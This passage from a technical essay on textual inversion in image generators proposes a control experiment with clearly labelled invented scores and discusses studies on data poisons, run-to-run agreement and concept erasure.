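This function never has more than one peak, whatever flips the network is given, but the mixture requires two, at 0.2 and 0.8. The argument covers only prompts made of ordinary flips, so the experiment was needed to show that soft prompts have the same limit here. Similarly, if no search can reach a target in an image generator, the model might be unable to represent it.

### A test with three kinds of target

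A control experiment for textual inversion could work as follows:

1. Choose 20 targets of each of three kinds. Named things are ordinary objects such as umbrellas. New objects are computer renderings that combine familiar parts and materials at random, such as a wicker kettle with crab legs. Scrambled objects are the same renderings with the area inside the outline cut into small tiles and rearranged.
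2. Make five pictures of each target, all from the front but with different backgrounds. Use the same rearrangement in all five pictures of a scrambled object.
3. Run ten searches per target from different starting words. Keep the number of steps, the learning rate and the length of the vector the same throughout.
4. Generate pictures with the training templates and with new sentences.
5. Score likeness so that 0 means no better than the starting word and 1 means as similar as the target's own pictures are to each other.

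The following scores are invented to show how one might interpret the results:

| Outcome | Named things | New objects | Scrambled objects | Explanation it favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.05 | Stored concepts |
| B | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 | Combinations of parts |
| C | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 | Perturbations |

In outcome A, the search works well only for things the model has already learned. In outcome B, it can also build new things if they have recognizable parts. In outcome C, it can produce almost anything. Named things score 0.80 in all three outcomes, so testing only familiar objects cannot distinguish the explanations.

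If scores vary between targets with a standard deviation of 0.2, the difference between the mean scores of two groups of 20 targets has a standard error of 0.2 · √(2/20), or about 0.06. The large gaps in the table would clearly exceed this error, but a gap of 0.05 could easily be due to chance.

Bayes' theorem shows how the control searches affect what we can infer from a success:

odds(stored | success) = odds(stored) × P(success | stored) / P(success | not stored)

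Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the search succeeds for 90% of stored concepts. If it also succeeds for 10% of targets that the model never stored, a success multiplies the odds that the concept was stored by 9. If it succeeds for 80% of those unstored targets, a success multiplies the odds by only 1.125, which is very weak evidence.

Outcome C would not prove that every pseudo-word is a perturbation, because the search might still find a stored concept when there is one. If the score for scrambled objects fell from 0.70 to 0.15 in the new sentences while the score for named things stayed near 0.80, the two kinds of vector probably work differently.

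A vector for a stored concept may still work poorly in new sentences if it is too long or attracts too much attention, so this failure alone doesn't show that the optimizer built the input. Keeping the vector's length fixed removes one of these causes. It would also help to check that the scoring network can tell one scrambled object from another, since otherwise a low score might come from the network rather than the vector.

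### What a vector learns from poisoned images

Some artists alter their pictures almost invisibly before publishing them, to stop others from training a model on them. These alterations, called data poisons, are another way to see what textual inversion takes from its training images. Styborski, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?*, tested six poisons on Stable Diffusion 1.5, using five photographs of each of ten objects. After training on clean photographs, the generated pictures had an average DINOv2 similarity of 0.44 to the originals. A poison that raises the denoising loss reduced this to 0.10.

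Low similarity alone could mean that the search learned nothing, so Styborski and colleagues tracked the loss separately inside and outside the object. Training on clean photographs lowered the loss mainly on the object, while training on poisoned ones lowered it by the same proportion in both areas. The vector had evidently encoded something spread over the whole image.

They also measured which parts of the image the pseudo-word affected, using

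sensitivity = E[ ‖ε̂(zₜ, t, c) − ε̂(zₜ, t, c′)‖² ]

Here c is the encoder output for the prompt, and c′ is the output after replacing the pseudo-word's embedding with a random vocabulary vector. Computing this at each position in the latent maps the pseudo-word's influence. After 500 training steps on clean photographs, the influence was concentrated on the object, but after training on poisoned photographs it extended far beyond the object, mainly at noise levels from about 0 to 600 out of 1,000.

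The map already highlighted the object before any training. Styborski and colleagues take this to mean that the model can connect an unknown word with an unknown object. A simpler explanation is that their prompt, which placed the pseudo-word on a grass-covered field, described everything else in the picture. A map centred on the object is therefore not evidence of a stored concept.

Low and middle noise levels matter most because the gradient for the pseudo-word is large only there, as Styborski and colleagues found when they measured it at 21 noise levels. With no noise in the latent, the denoiser has no information about the noise it should predict, so its best estimate is zero whatever the prompt. At the highest levels, the latent is almost pure noise, and the denoiser can return its input. Mahajan and colleagues found that the prompt hardly changes the loss at noise levels below about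 400. Both findings can be true, because gradients for individual noise samples can be large and still mostly cancel when averaged.

They also tried retraining the pseudo-words using only noise levels of 600 and above, or counting only the loss on the object. Their full method compresses the images as JPEGs, uses noise levels of 500 and above, and counts the loss on the object plus a small margin. The table gives DINOv2 similarity to the clean photographs.

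| Training images | Standard | Levels 600 and above | Loss on the object only | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Poison that raises the denoising loss | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| Poison that lowers the denoising loss | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| Poison that misleads the autoencoder | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.44 |

Avoiding the low noise levels doubled likeness for the poison that raises the loss but reduced it for the one that lowers the loss. Averaged over all six poisons, likeness rose only from 0.18 to 0.21, so the noise-level explanation fits some poisons much better than others. Ignoring the background raised likeness for every poison, bringing the average to 0.36.

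Training the pseudo-word lowered the loss on a poison, even though nobody would expect the model to have a concept of it. A falling loss is therefore not evidence that the search has found a stored concept. But poisons are not neutral controls, because their makers optimize them to affect models of this kind. The scrambled objects would be a fairer test of how easily a vector can be trained to represent arbitrary content.

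### Agreement between repeated runs

If each concept had a single location in token embedding space, repeated searches should end near it. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Reproducibility and Consensus* (2023) ran textual inversion six times per concept, for 2,000 steps each. Three runs minimized every controllable source of randomness, and the other three varied those sources. The paper then plotted the embeddings along the two directions in which they varied most. For some concepts, small random errors grew during training and moved the final embedding.

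The plots cannot show whether the separated embeddings produced different pictures. Agreement between runs that started from the same word would also be hard to interpret, since a short search may stay near its starting point.

*Exploring the Hidden Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation* (2025) notes that, in language models, Kuratov and colleagues' vectors for the same text were often far apart when the searches started from different random points. These vectors did the same job almost perfectly, so the distance between inputs is a poor guide to whether they work alike. The vase vectors beside different anchor words support the same conclusion.

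Together, these results make a single address per concept unlikely, but a stored concept could have many addresses. A better comparison would look at the pictures that different runs produce for new prompts:

agreement = 1 − (average difference between runs for one target) / (average difference between targets)

A value near 1 would mean the runs produce nearly the same object, even if their vectors are far apart. A value near 0 would mean two runs for one target differ as much as runs for two different targets. Details that the photographs do not show, such as the back of the mug, should be scored separately, because the photographs make the runs agree on everything else.

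### Whether a concept was really absent

Experiments with new concepts depend on knowing that the concepts were absent from the model's training data. Styborski and colleagues collected their ten objects for such experiments, but the set includes a Coke can as well as a fish doll. They acknowledge that large training datasets probably contain the common objects, and presume that the rare ones are absent from most such datasets. The search for the Coke can may therefore have found a concept the model had already stored.

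A better safeguard is to test with material published after the model was trained, as Kuratov and colleagues did with recent fan fiction. For image generators, someone could render random objects after the model's release. Each object would certainly be new, though its parts would not be.

The opposite case is a model that has seen a concept but lacks a working word for it. Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025) report in *M-ErasureBench* that learned inputs can evoke concepts whose names a model no longer responds to. They conclude that the connection between text and images has been disrupted but the concept has not been fully removed. The name and the visual ability must be at least partly separate, because if the model had lost both, no other input could evoke the concept. However, a learned input might also rebuild the subject from its parts, so a good picture does not prove that the original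 representation is intact. Either way, a model's failure to respond to a word is poor evidence that it cannot draw the thing.
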